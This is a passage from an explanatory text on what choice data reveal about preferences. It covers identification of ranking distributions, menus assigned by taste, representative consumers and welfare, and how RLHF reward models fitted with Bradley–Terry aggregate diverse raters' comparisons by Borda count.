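Many other questions have a definite answer. Sher and colleagues show that choice shares determine how many people would be better off with one menu than with another. To compare menus A and B, the observer needs to know what people choose when everything in both is available. Those who choose something found only in A prefer A, those who choose something found only in B prefer B, and the rest do not care. If a shop wants to replace a with b and keep c, for example, it can offer all three to a representative group of customers. If 50 percent choose a, 30 percent b and 20 percent c, the replacement would harm half of the customers, benefit 30 percent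 and make no difference to the rest.

The method also works for three menus at a time, but it can fail for four. If each of the four menus contains a single option, ranking the menus is the same as ranking the options, so Fishburn's example applies.

Choice shares also determine how many people rank a given option first, second, third and so on. In both of Fishburn's populations, half the people rank option a first and the other half rank it second. An observer can therefore apply Borda's rule, which depends only on the positions of the options, and Condorcet's method, which depends only on how many people prefer each option to each of the others.

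The choice of a first page in the online shopping example also remains possible if the observer has data on how comparable shoppers choose when they make no mistakes. The ideal first page for a shopper contains that shopper's two best products. The share of shoppers whose two best products are a and c is

[P(a | {a, b, d}) − P(a | {a, b, c, d})] + [P(c | {b, c, d}) − P(c | {a, b, c, d})].

The first bracket is the share of shoppers who rank c first and a second, since they take a only when c is missing. The second is the share who rank a first and c second. The observer can repeat the calculation for each pair to find the page that is ideal for the most shoppers, without knowing the full distribution of rankings.

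### Bounds on the distribution of rankings

When the data do not determine what share of people have a certain ranking, they may still narrow it to a range. Sher and colleagues use linear programming to find the smallest and largest shares that fit the observed choices. In Fishburn's example, the share of people who prefer both a to b and c to d can be anything from zero to 50 percent.

Larger majorities give a narrower range. Suppose everyone still prefers a and b to c and d, but 80 percent prefer a to b and 70 percent prefer c to d. At least 50 percent must then have both preferences, because only 20 percent lack the first and 30 percent lack the second. At most 70 percent can have both. The same method works if the observer has data on only some of the menus, although the ranges are usually wider.

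To get a single answer, researchers often assume that some rankings do not occur. Chambers and Turansick (2024), in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice*, calculate how much they have to rule out. If there are n options and choice shares are to determine the distribution whatever it is, the researcher can allow at most (n − 2)2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 rankings:

| Options | Possible rankings | Most rankings a researcher can allow |
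|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 322 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 |

With nine options, the researcher must therefore exclude over 99.5 percent of all rankings. Even this may not be enough, because it also matters which rankings remain. Fishburn's four rankings are far fewer than the limit of 18 for four options, yet his two populations, which contain only those rankings, produce the same choice shares. But choice shares do determine the distribution if the only rankings are a ≻ b ≻ c, b ≻ c ≻ a and c ≻ a ≻ b, which can produce a cycle of majorities.

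Excluding many rankings can be reasonable if the options have a natural order. With basic, medium and full insurance, one might assume that if someone prefers a fuller plan to a cheaper one, so does everyone more worried about risk. This *single-crossing* assumption allows at most seven rankings of four options, and it always makes the distribution identifiable.

However, the assumption can settle exactly what the data leave open. Under single crossing, only population 1 fits Fishburn's data if the researcher takes the natural order to be a, b, c, d, and only population 2 fits if the order is a, b, d, c. Elchin Suleymanov instead assumes that once we know which options are in the top part of a person's ranking, knowing their order does not help us predict the order of the bottom part. Under this assumption, each of Fishburn's four rankings has a share of 25 percent. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness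 of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) explains that for any choice shares compatible with random utility, exactly one distribution of this kind fits. The shares can therefore never refute Suleymanov's assumption, and a researcher needs some other reason to believe it.

Information about the products may not help either. Sher and colleagues consider products with several features, such as speed and fuel economy, and assume that everyone prefers more of each. If some four products are each better than each of the other three on at least one feature, people can still rank the four in any order, so Fishburn's problem still arises.

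Prices can be more useful. Sher and colleagues assume that a dollar is worth the same to a person whichever product they buy, and that all the products' prices vary independently over a wide enough range. A person buys product 1 unless another product's extra value to them exceeds its extra price. The share who buy product 1 at given prices therefore shows how many people value every other product, relative to product 1, by less than the price difference. With enough different prices, the observer can recover the whole distribution of what people would pay, including how their valuations of the products are related. But few markets have prices that vary this much, and the assumption about money is most plausible for purchases that are small compared with a person's income.

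### When people sort into menus by taste

All these results require the groups of people who face different menus to have the same distribution of preferences. Outside experiments, this is often false. Shops stock what local customers like, and insurance brokers present plans they expect a household to want.

*Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a food delivery platform with a sushi restaurant, a, and a pizzeria, b. Half of the users prefer a and half prefer b. An expensive sushi restaurant, c, then joins the platform, and everyone ranks it last. The platform shows c to users it predicts will like sushi. Its predictions are sometimes wrong, so 90 percent of sushi lovers and 10 percent of pizza lovers see c.

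Among users who see only a and b, 10 percent order from a, compared with 90 percent of those who also see c. Yet c has no effect on anyone. If every user saw the same list, 50 percent would order from a whether or not the list included c. Because a is nine times as popular among users who see c, an analyst might wrongly conclude that the expensive restaurant acts as a decoy that makes the cheaper sushi look attractive. The random utility model rules out such an effect.

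Wang proves that if the menus people see can depend on their tastes, any choice shares are compatible with rational choice. We can always explain the shares by supposing that everyone who chose x from menu M likes x best of all the options and saw M for that reason. Border's three majorities of 75 percent could arise if most of the people offered {a, b} liked a best, most of those offered {b, c} liked b best, and most of those offered {a, c} liked c best. So when data fail McFadden and Richter's condition, the reason may be irrational choice or the sorting of people into menus by taste.

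This objection applies less to Kitamura and Stoye's data, because households in the same year face roughly the same prices whatever their tastes. But a household's menu also depends on its total spending, which may depend on its preferences. Kitamura and Stoye use household income to adjust for this statistically.

Wang shows that even with sorting, the observer can find bounds by accounting for how many people see each menu. In the delivery example, half of the users see the long list and half see the short one, so 45 percent of all users order a from the long list and 5 percent order a from the short list. Both lists contain a and b, and nobody orders c, so each user reveals which of a and b they prefer. Therefore, exactly 50 percent would choose a if everyone saw the short list.

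If everyone saw the long list, between 45 and 50 percent would choose a. The exact share is unknown because the observer cannot tell whether the 5 percent who ordered a from the short list, which did not include c, would have chosen c instead. The bounds still show that adding c cannot increase the share of people who choose a.

The same figures also show the sorting. At most 50 percent of users would choose a from the long list, and 45 percent of all users saw that list and ordered a. So at least 90 percent of those who would choose a from the long list saw it, compared with 50 percent of users overall.

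The bounds are much wider if menus have less in common. Suppose half of the users see {a, c} and 80 percent of them choose a, while the other half see {b, d}. If users were assigned to menus at random, we could conclude that 80 percent of all users prefer a to c. If they may have sorted into menus by taste, we know only that 40 percent of all users prefer a to c and 10 percent prefer c to a. The share who prefer a could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent, and showing the same menus to more people in the same way would not narrow that range.

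Data from several places can remove the remaining uncertainty if the platform sorts people in the same way everywhere. Wang assumes that a user's chance of seeing a menu depends only on what that user would choose from it, and that this chance is the same in every city. Let g be the probability that someone who prefers a to b sees the short list {a, b}, and h the same probability for someone who prefers b. In the first city, 5 percent of all users see this list and order a, and 45 percent see it and order b. Suppose that the figures in a second city are 8 and 18 percent. Since everyone prefers one of the two restaurants to the other,

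0.05/g + 0.45/h = 1 and 0.08/g + 0.18/h = 1.

The solution is g = 0.1 and h = 0.9. So 50 percent of users in the first city prefer a (0.05/0.1), and 80 percent in the second do (0.08/0.1). An analyst who looked only at orders from the short list would put the figures at 10 and 31 percent.

The method needs at least as many cities as options on the menu, and tastes must differ between the cities. It can give wrong answers if the platform uses different algorithms in different cities, for instance because it is running an experiment. A third city would provide a check, because it would add an equation without adding an unknown. If no g and h satisfied all three equations, at least one assumption would have to be false, though we couldn't tell which from the equations.

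## Treating a population as one person

Economists often add up everyone's purchases instead of estimating how preferences are distributed. They treat the total as the choices of one imaginary person, the *representative consumer*, whose income is everyone's income combined. They work out this person's preferences from the totals and use them to predict how the population will respond to changes such as a new tax. Many also conclude that the population is better off whenever the representative consumer is.

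Treating a population as one person can predict its purchases correctly and still lead to wrong conclusions about its welfare. A *positive* representative consumer buys exactly what the population buys in total, at all prices and total incomes. A *normative* one also has preferences that measure the population's welfare. It must at least not prefer a situation in which every actual person is worse off. The theory assumes that everyone in the population chooses what is best for them, so any errors come from adding people up, not from frames or mistakes.

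### Gorman's condition

In general, total demand depends on who has the money. W. M. Gorman found the condition under which it depends only on prices and total income. Let vᵢ(p, mᵢ) be *indirect utility*, the highest level of welfare that person i can reach with income mᵢ at prices p. Gorman's condition is that, for every person,

vᵢ(p, mᵢ) = aᵢ(p) + b(p)mᵢ.

The function aᵢ can differ from person to person, but b must be the same for everyone. If p is the price of one good and all other prices are fixed, person i buys

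−(aᵢ′(p) + b′(p)mᵢ) / b(p)

units of it, where the prime marks the rate of change with price. An extra dollar of income changes this amount by −b′(p)/b(p), which is the same for everyone. As Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) put it, the lines that relate each person's purchases to their income are straight and have a common slope. Differences in taste shift a person's line up or down, so they affect the level of total demand, but moving a dollar from one person to another leaves the total unchanged.

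The condition also makes the representative consumer's welfare equal to the sum of everyone's welfare. Adding up the equation over all people gives Σaᵢ(p) + b(p)M, where M is total income, and this is the indirect utility of a single person with income M.

Suppose Ann and Ben each have $100 to spend on fuel and other goods. Ann needs 20 units of fuel for a draughty house and spends half of her remaining money on more fuel. Ben has no such need and spends half of his income on fuel. Their indirect utilities are (m − 20p)/√p and m/√p, so b(p) is 1/√p for both. The representative consumer has $200, needs 20 units of fuel and spends half of the remaining money on more. If the price rises from $1 to $4, the figures are:

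| | Ann | Ben | Ann and Ben together | Representative consumer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel bought at $1 | 60 | 50 | 110 | 110 |
| Fuel bought at $4 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 35 | 35 |
| Income loss at the old price that would be equally bad | $70 | $50 | $120 | $120 |

Now suppose Ben spends only a quarter of his income on fuel, so his indirect utility is m divided by the fourth root of p. If $20 moves from Ann to Ben when the price is $1, she buys 10 units less and he buys only 5 more. Their total demand falls by 5 units although their combined income is unchanged, so no single consumer with that income could reproduce their total demand for every division of the money.

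But if Ann and Ben always have equal incomes, a positive representative consumer exists even in this case. This person needs 16 units of fuel, spends three eighths of their remaining money on more fuel, and buys exactly as much as Ann and Ben do together at any price at which Ann can afford her 20 units. Yet using this person to measure the total loss from the price rise gives the wrong figure. The rise is as bad for them as losing $103, while Ann loses the equivalent of $70 and Ben $29, or $99 in total.

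Few populations satisfy Gorman's condition, which requires a poor family to spend the same share of an extra $100 on food as a rich one. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, calls this unrealistic and instead assumes that prices and total income determine each person's income, as when everyone has a fixed share. This assumption rules out pure redistribution, such as moving $20 from Ann to Ben, and makes total demand a function of prices and total income. Even then, a representative consumer typically does not exist if there are more than two goods.

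### A representative who disagrees with everyone

When a representative consumer exists, the error can be much worse than Ann and Ben's $4. *The consistency of welfare judgements with a representative consumer* (Dow and Werlang, 1986) shows that the representative consumer's utility can rise while every actual consumer becomes worse off. Jerison calls such a representative consumer *Pareto inconsistent* and gives an example with two people, two goods and equal incomes.

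In situation A, both goods have the same price. In situation B, the first good costs twice as much and both people have 75 percent more income. The example begins with preferences that make each person exactly as well off in B as in A. One person uses the goods in fixed proportions, while the other will substitute one for the other, so they need slightly different compensation for smaller price rises. For a 50 percent rise, for example, the person who uses fixed proportions needs 37.5 percent more income and the other person needs 38.7 percent more.

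Jerison then changes their preferences so that each buys much less of the first good whenever they are worse off than in A. This doesn't affect how either of them compares A with B. If someone's income rises just enough at each step to offset the higher price, they are never worse off than in A. Their purchases at each step are therefore the same as before the change in preferences, and they still need 75 percent more income by the end.

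Someone who buys ten units needs about ten cents of compensation when the price rises by one cent, so the representative consumer's compensation depends on how much the two people buy on average. This average compensation is slightly too low for one of them, who becomes a little worse off than in A and buys much less of the first good. The next price rise requires less compensation on average, so both people become worse off and buy even less. By the time the price has doubled, the representative consumer has needed only 12 percent more income.

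Suppose the price doubles and everyone's income rises by 50 percent. Both people are worse off, but the representative consumer is better off. Total demand doesn't reveal this discrepancy, because it is exactly what one perfectly rational person would buy.

The preferences in this example are strange. If the person who is willing to substitute becomes 1 percent worse off than in A, they buy 63 percent less of the first good than they otherwise would. In a later version of *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, Jerison (2006) shows that inconsistencies this large require a *Giffen good*, which the representative consumer buys more of when its price rises. In Jerison's first example, from 1984, the preferences were more ordinary, and a payment of less than 0.5 percent of total income would have removed the disagreement.

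The representative consumer's errors are also limited. Suppose that in situation A the population could have afforded everything it buys in situation B, with money to spare. Then at least one person could have afforded their own B purchases in A with money to spare, and was better off in A. The representative consumer can therefore disagree with everyone in the population at once only about situations that purchases do not rank directly in this way.

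The representative consumer is normative if someone continually redistributes income to maximise a fixed measure of social welfare, a result that goes back to Paul Samuelson. *Social Indifference Curves and Aggregate Demand* (Varian, 1981) extends this result to governments that use other instruments, such as taxes on goods. Real governments may not behave like this, and total demand cannot show whether they do. *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* (Jerison, 2023) proves that a representative consumer can exist even if no measure of social welfare would make the actual distribution of income optimal.

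Dow and Werlang show that whenever the representative consumer is not Pareto inconsistent, some measure of social welfare matches that consumer's preferences. Jerison points out that a policymaker might not choose this measure. It could, for example, give little weight to the poor.

### Kirman's critique and the defence

Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, raises four objections to representative consumers in macroeconomics, one of which is Pareto inconsistency. Another is that we have no good reason to expect a population to behave like one rational person. Hugo Sonnenschein and Gérard Debreu had shown in the 1970s that rational individuals can produce almost any pattern of total demand, as long as it is continuous, respects the overall budget and depends only on relative prices.

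Kirman and Koch proved that the result still holds if everyone has the same preferences and almost the same income. So even if economists could establish that everyone in a data set shares one welfare preference, they would need further assumptions to treat the total as one person's choices. One sufficient assumption is that preferences are also *homothetic*, which means that people with different incomes divide their spending between goods in the same proportions when they face the same prices.

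Kirman also objects that a policy can change who the representative consumer is. For example, limits on how much investors may borrow to buy shares affect only some investors. Kupiec and Sharpe found that a representative investor who matched the market before such a limit no longer matched it afterwards, so predictions based on how the original one would react are misleading.

When data conflict with a model of the representative consumer, the mistake may lie in treating everybody as one person rather than in the theory of individual behaviour. In the United States, for instance, total consumption changes less in response to income than a standard theory of saving predicts for a single consumer. Clarida built a model in which people of different ages all follow that theory, and its total consumption was as smooth as in the real data.

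In an example by Grandmont, people's preferences vary so much that total demand is well behaved even if individuals do not maximise anything and only stay within their budgets. Well-behaved total demand is therefore weak evidence that anyone is choosing well.

Kirman concludes that the representative consumer "deserves a decent burial". Jerison considers this too harsh, because most macroeconomic models use homothetic preferences, which keep Pareto inconsistencies small. Robert Lucas had calculated that a representative consumer would give up 42 percent of initial consumption to raise its growth rate from 3 to 6 percent a year. Jerison asked whether this surprisingly strong preference for growth could be an artefact of treating many consumers as one. In Jerison's examples, the income that actual consumers need as compensation differs from the representative's by less than 3.4 percent. These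 examples appear close to the worst possible for interest rates that would produce this change in growth.

Applied economists have a different defence for models in which people choose between brands or other close substitutes. In *Discrete-Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory*, Dubé, Joo and Kim prove that a broad class of these models always has a normative representative consumer, even if people's tastes and incomes differ. The result requires products that people can buy in any quantity. For indivisible products, they find that the usual link between demand and a single consumer's preferences does not hold.

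These defences answer the objection that the representative consumer might disagree with everyone. But most policies benefit some people and harm others. Jerison's limits do not apply in those cases, because there is no unanimous preference to compare with the representative consumer's.

### Average losses when people differ freely

Averaging each person's loss from a price rise, instead of using a representative consumer, generally requires more than cross-sectional data. *Individual Heterogeneity and Average Welfare* (Hausman and Newey, 2016) shows that this is true even with an unlimited sample and preferences that are unrelated to people's prices and incomes.

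They measure a person's loss by the drop in income that would have been just as bad at the old price, as in the table for Ann and Ben. Economists call this *exact consumer surplus*. Calculating it requires knowing how the same person's purchases would change with price and income, but the cross-section shows each person at only one price and one income.

Suppose half of the people with an income of $30,000 buy 400 gallons of gasoline a year and half buy 600. Of those with $40,000, half buy 500 gallons and half buy 700. An extra $10,000 might lead everyone to buy 100 gallons more, or it might lead those who buy 400 to buy 700 and those who buy 600 to buy 500. An observer would see the same figures in both cases.

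If an extra dollar changes everyone's purchases by the same amount, this ambiguity doesn't matter, because Gorman's condition holds and the observer can calculate the average loss from average purchases. But if people respond differently to income, two populations can look identical in every cross-section and still have different average losses.

In the supplement to their paper, Hausman and Newey give an example in which an extra dollar raises purchases twice as much for half of the people as for the other half. They compare this population with another in which people rank in the same order, from smallest buyer to largest, at every price and income. They report average losses of 0.070673 and 0.070774. Calculated exactly, the averages differ by less than 0.01 percent. The larger gap between the reported figures is within the chance error of the second, which is an average of 50,000 random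 draws.

An observer who can limit how strongly people respond to income can also limit the average loss. Let q̄(p) be the average amount that people with a given income buy at price p, and suppose the price rises from p₀ to p₁. If an extra dollar raised everyone's purchases by k units, the average loss would be

S(k) = ∫ q̄(p) e^(−k(p − p₀)) dp,

where the integral runs from p₀ to p₁. If people's responses differ but all lie between k₁ and k₂, with k₁ the smaller, the true average loss lies between S(k₂) and S(k₁). For a good that nobody buys less of when they become richer, k₁ can be zero, and the upper limit is simply the area under the average demand curve.

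For example, suppose households buy an average of 1,000 gallons of gasoline a year, and a tax of 10 cents a gallon gradually reduces this to 980. If an extra dollar of income raises a household's purchases by at most 0.05 gallons and never lowers them, the average loss is between $98.75 and $99.00. The range is narrow because losing about $99 changes a household's purchases by no more than five gallons.

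The tax raises $98 per household, so the *deadweight loss*, the part of the total loss that does not become tax revenue, is between $0.75 and $1.00. The ranges for the total loss and the deadweight loss are both $0.25 wide, which is only a quarter of a percent of the total loss but a quarter of the deadweight loss.

Hausman and Newey found the same contrast when they applied their method to gasoline purchases in a 2001 survey of American households. The bounds on the average loss were tight, and those on the average deadweight loss were wider. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain that the assumed limits on income responses matter little when people spend a small part of their income on the good. For housing or medical care, the bounds could be much wider.

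### One default for people with different stakes

A firm or government that sets one default for everyone needs to know how much people gain or lose, as well as how many prefer each option. Benkert and Netzer note that the shares of people who prefer each option can be enough to find the frame that leads to the best choice for a majority. Under that frame, the minority may still lose more than the majority gains.

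Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enrol 100 employees in a pension plan automatically. Seventy would gain the equivalent of $100 a year from being in the plan. The other 30 would lose by it, because they have expensive debts to pay off first. Compared with leaving everyone out by default, the total effect of automatic enrolment depends on what happens to these 30:

| The 30 employees who are better off outside the plan | Total effect of automatic enrolment |
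|---|---|
| never change the default and lose $200 each | $7,000 − $6,000 = +$1,000 |
| never change the default and lose $400 each | $7,000 − $12,000 = −$5,000 |
| would lose $400 each, but opt out with an effort worth $150 | $7,000 − $4,500 = +$2,500 |

Seventy percent of employees prefer the plan in all three cases. In the second, the minority's losses outweigh the majority's gains. The third has the same stakes, but the employees who would lose most opt out. If signing up takes an effort worth $150, the 70 who prefer the plan would not sign up for a gain of $100, so they benefit from automatic enrolment. The best default therefore depends partly on why people keep defaults. People who weigh the effort of changing a default lose no more than the value of that effort by keeping it, but people who never notice the default can lose any amount.

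At the insurance firm that Goldin and Reck studied, the estimates of how many employees prefer enrolment do not show which of these cases applies. Goldin and Reck suggest combining such estimates with changes in price to measure how much people have at stake. For example, the firm could offer randomly chosen employees an extra $200 a year for being in the plan and estimate again how many prefer it. If most of those who had preferred to stay out switched, those who switched must have been losing less than $200 a year from enrolment.

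Adding up dollars also assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone. If the 30 employees with debts in the first row of the table are poorer and a dollar matters 20 percent more to them, their losses count as $7,200 and automatic enrolment does slightly more harm than good. Employees' choices can reveal how many dollars each would give up to avoid the plan, but how to weigh one employee's dollar against another's is an ethical question.

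## One reward model from many raters' comparisons

AI developers who train a model on people's comparisons also treat a population as one person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang call this person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025). As with the representative consumer, what suits the mythical user can be bad for the people whose choices the developers combined.

The training method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters see a prompt and two answers from a model, and choose the better one. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. Developers use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score. They then train the original model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

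To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*. If r(y) is the score of answer y, a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ is the *logistic function*. If two answers have the same score, each wins half of the time. An answer whose score is 1 higher wins 73 percent of the time, and one whose score is 3 higher wins 95 percent. Developers choose the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

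A single function r represents what every rater wants, so the model assumes that their preferences are identical and treats any disagreement between them as random error. If 60 percent of raters choose y₁ over y₂, y₁ gets a score 0.405 higher. The result is the same whether every rater is undecided and leans slightly towards y₁, or 60 percent firmly prefer y₁ and 40 percent firmly prefer y₂.

### Raters with different scores

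Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which half of the raters are of type A and half are of type B. Each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the two types have different scores, which the paper calls rewards:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

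Averaged over the two types, y₁ beats y₂ in 49.8 percent of comparisons and y₃ in 57.5 percent, and y₂ beats y₃ in 52.0 percent. No single set of Bradley–Terry scores can produce all three figures. In a Bradley–Terry model, the odds of y₁ beating y₂ equal the odds of y₁ beating y₃ multiplied by the odds of y₃ beating y₂. That product is 1.35 × 0.92, or about 1.25, so y₁ should beat y₂ in 55 percent of comparisons, not 49.8 percent.

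The fitted scores therefore have to be a compromise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that they rank answers by *Borda count*, which is an answer's average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative. If D(z) is the probability of drawing answer z, the Borda count of y is

B(y) = Σ D(z) P(y ≻ z),

where the sum runs over all answers z and P(y ≻ y) is one half.

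Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Suppose developers draw both answers in each pair independently from D. With unlimited data, maximising the likelihood means minimising

L(r) = −Σ D(y) D(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs. At the minimum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to L. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

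Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = B(y).

The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for y, and the right-hand side is the actual one. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the score r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

If all raters share one reward function and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the Borda count ranks answers in the same order as that function, and the method works as intended. Otherwise, the developers are combining the raters' preferences using Borda's voting rule, perhaps without knowing it. Shirali and colleagues show that the same is true of *direct preference optimization*, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

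The proof requires that each answer be free to have any score and that the best-fitting scores be finite, which Siththaranjan and colleagues ensure by adding a small penalty for large scores. It also requires that the two answers in each pair be drawn independently from the same distribution. If some answers are mostly compared with strong answers and others mostly with weak ones, the left-hand side is a different function for each answer, and the order of the scores need not match the Borda count.

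Real reward models don't satisfy the first of these conditions exactly, because one set of parameters determines the scores of all answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and others about reward models that calculate scores as a weighted sum of an answer's features. Such a model can give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers, which Borda's rule never does. This can happen because the weights are fitted to all the comparisons at once, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong.

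Some developers also take a majority vote among raters on each pair before fitting the scores. This discards the difference between a narrow majority and a unanimous vote. The fitted scores then follow the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many other answers each one beats in a majority vote.

### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

An answer's Borda count depends on the answers it is compared with, so developers can change the ranking by changing the mix of answers they draw, even if no rater changes their mind. In the example with types A and B, suppose developers draw y₁ and y₂ equally often and y₃ only 2 percent of the time. The Borda counts of y₁ and y₂ are then 0.5005 and 0.5014, so y₂ ranks higher. If the share of y₃ rises to 4 percent, the counts are 0.5020 and 0.5018, and y₁ ranks higher because it does better against y₃ than y₂ does. Collecting more comparisons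 would not remove this effect, since these figures already assume unlimited data.

The differences here are tiny but can be much larger. Shirali and colleagues also consider a third answer that both types value at 2 instead of 4. Without it, y₂ narrowly beats y₁. If developers add it and draw all three answers equally often, y₁ has a Borda count of 0.62 and y₂ has 0.55. Nobody likes the new answer best, and it doesn't change the average rewards of the other two.

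Something similar can happen by accident when a model writes the answers for comparison. It may express one idea in twenty slightly different ways and another in only two. Versions of the first idea then make up most of the opponents and strongly influence all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide when two answers count as close.

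Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to see whether such reversals are likely with real opinions. In one survey question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing from four options ranging from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers divided respondents into Republicans (45 percent), Democrats (48 percent) and people who leaned towards neither party, and estimated each group's reward for each option from how often its members chose it.

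When all options are equally common opponents, the third option has the highest Borda count, although each group ranks it only second or third. The fourth, "not at all likely", has the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability from some options to others is enough to change which option comes first by Borda count. The Borda ranking depended on the sampling in 306 of 1,519 survey questions (20 percent), and the top option depended on it in 136.

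These figures are only a rough guide to AI training. The respondents each picked one answer about themselves instead of comparing pairs. To estimate the rewards, Shirali and colleagues also had to assume that all members of a group have the same reward function and that their answers differ only by chance. They criticise this assumption when others apply it to everyone. Still, the surveys show that the reversals can occur without carefully constructed numbers.

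### Strong and weak preferences

Borda count can also favour an answer with a low average reward. Shirali and colleagues give an example about the length of summaries, with three equally large groups of raters:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefer long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefer short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

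Raters who strongly prefer long summaries choose a medium summary over a long one 4.7 percent of the time. The other two groups each choose the medium one 73.1 percent of the time. On average, the medium summary is chosen over the long one 50.3 percent of the time. It beats the short summary by the same margin, and the short and long summaries tie. Medium summaries therefore get the highest score, even though they have the lowest average reward.

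A single Bradley–Terry model reproduces all three win rates exactly if the medium summary's score is 0.013 higher than each of the other two. Developers who checked the fit would have no reason to suspect that two thirds of their raters have strong and opposite preferences.

Even a difference of 0.013 can matter, depending on the penalty for changing the model's behaviour. If λ is the strength of that penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of a medium rather than a long summary by e^(0.013/λ). With λ = 1, the odds rise by about 1 percent. With λ = 0.01, they more than triple.

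The ranking differs from the average because σ flattens out. Raising a score difference from 0 to 1 increases the chance of winning by 23 percentage points, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds less than 3 points. A rater who feels strongly about an answer therefore affects its win rate only a little more than one with a moderate preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students with low incomes. The reward model learns to score this information low. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but poorer students may not find out how they could afford college.

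Differences between raters do not always cause this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except with some unusual distributions, the scores rank answers by average reward if raters' deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each answer. This condition fails when raters disagree more about some answers than others. For instance, people disagree far more about how useful it is to read about Pell Grants than about application deadlines.

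Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when developers combine comparisons that follow different criteria. They used a data set from the AI company Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless they were. The researchers then presented the fitted reward models with pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer:

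| Comparisons used for training | Harmful answer scores higher than safe one | Agreement with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The reward model trained on both kinds of comparison scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases. This shows that combining the data hides a conflict, but it is weak evidence about Borda count, because almost any compromise between the two criteria would give an intermediate result. The researchers also trained a model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. Judging answers by the low end of that range, which penalises answers about which the data conflict, reduced the figure to 13.4 percent, with 66.2 percent agreement about helpfulness.

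### Why comparisons do not reveal average reward

A better way of fitting the scores cannot solve the problem in general, because two populations can make the same comparisons and have different average rewards. Suppose there are only two answers:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who favour y₁ | all, by 0.405 | 70%, by 1.783 |
| Raters who favour y₂ | none | 30%, by 6 |
| Comparisons that y₁ wins | 60% | 60% |
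| Average reward favours | y₁, by 0.405 | y₂, by 0.552 |

In population 1, each rater chooses y₁ with probability σ(0.405), which is 60 percent. In population 2, the 70 percent who favour y₁ choose it 85.6 percent of the time, and the others choose it only 0.2 percent of the time. Overall, raters again choose y₁ in 60 percent of comparisons (0.7 × 0.856 + 0.3 × 0.002). But the average difference in reward in population 2 is 0.7 × 1.783 − 0.3 × 6, or −0.552, so y₂ is better on average.

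If each comparison comes from a different, anonymous rater, both populations produce independent choices with a 60 percent chance of y₁. No method can tell the populations apart from such data, so any method must give the wrong answer for at least one of them. Repeated labels from the same rater could distinguish them, because raters in population 2 rarely contradict themselves.

Shirali and colleagues prove that for any continuous model of choice, no method can be sure of doing better than guesswork. In one proof, they keep the average reward fixed but concentrate it in fewer and fewer people. Suppose 99 percent of raters are indifferent between y₁ and y₂ and 1 percent favour y₁ by 40.5. The average difference is again 0.405, but y₁ now wins only 50.5 percent of comparisons. Making the group with a preference smaller and its preference stronger can bring the win rate arbitrarily close to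 50 percent. Data from populations with opposite average preferences then look almost the same, and there is no upper limit on the number of comparisons needed to tell them apart.

### What the scores should measure

Whether Borda count is a flaw depends on what developers should aim for. Shirali and colleagues argue for average reward, starting from the fact that comparisons reveal each rater's rewards only up to a constant. Adding 10 to all of one rater's rewards changes none of that rater's choices, so it should not change which answer is best for the group.

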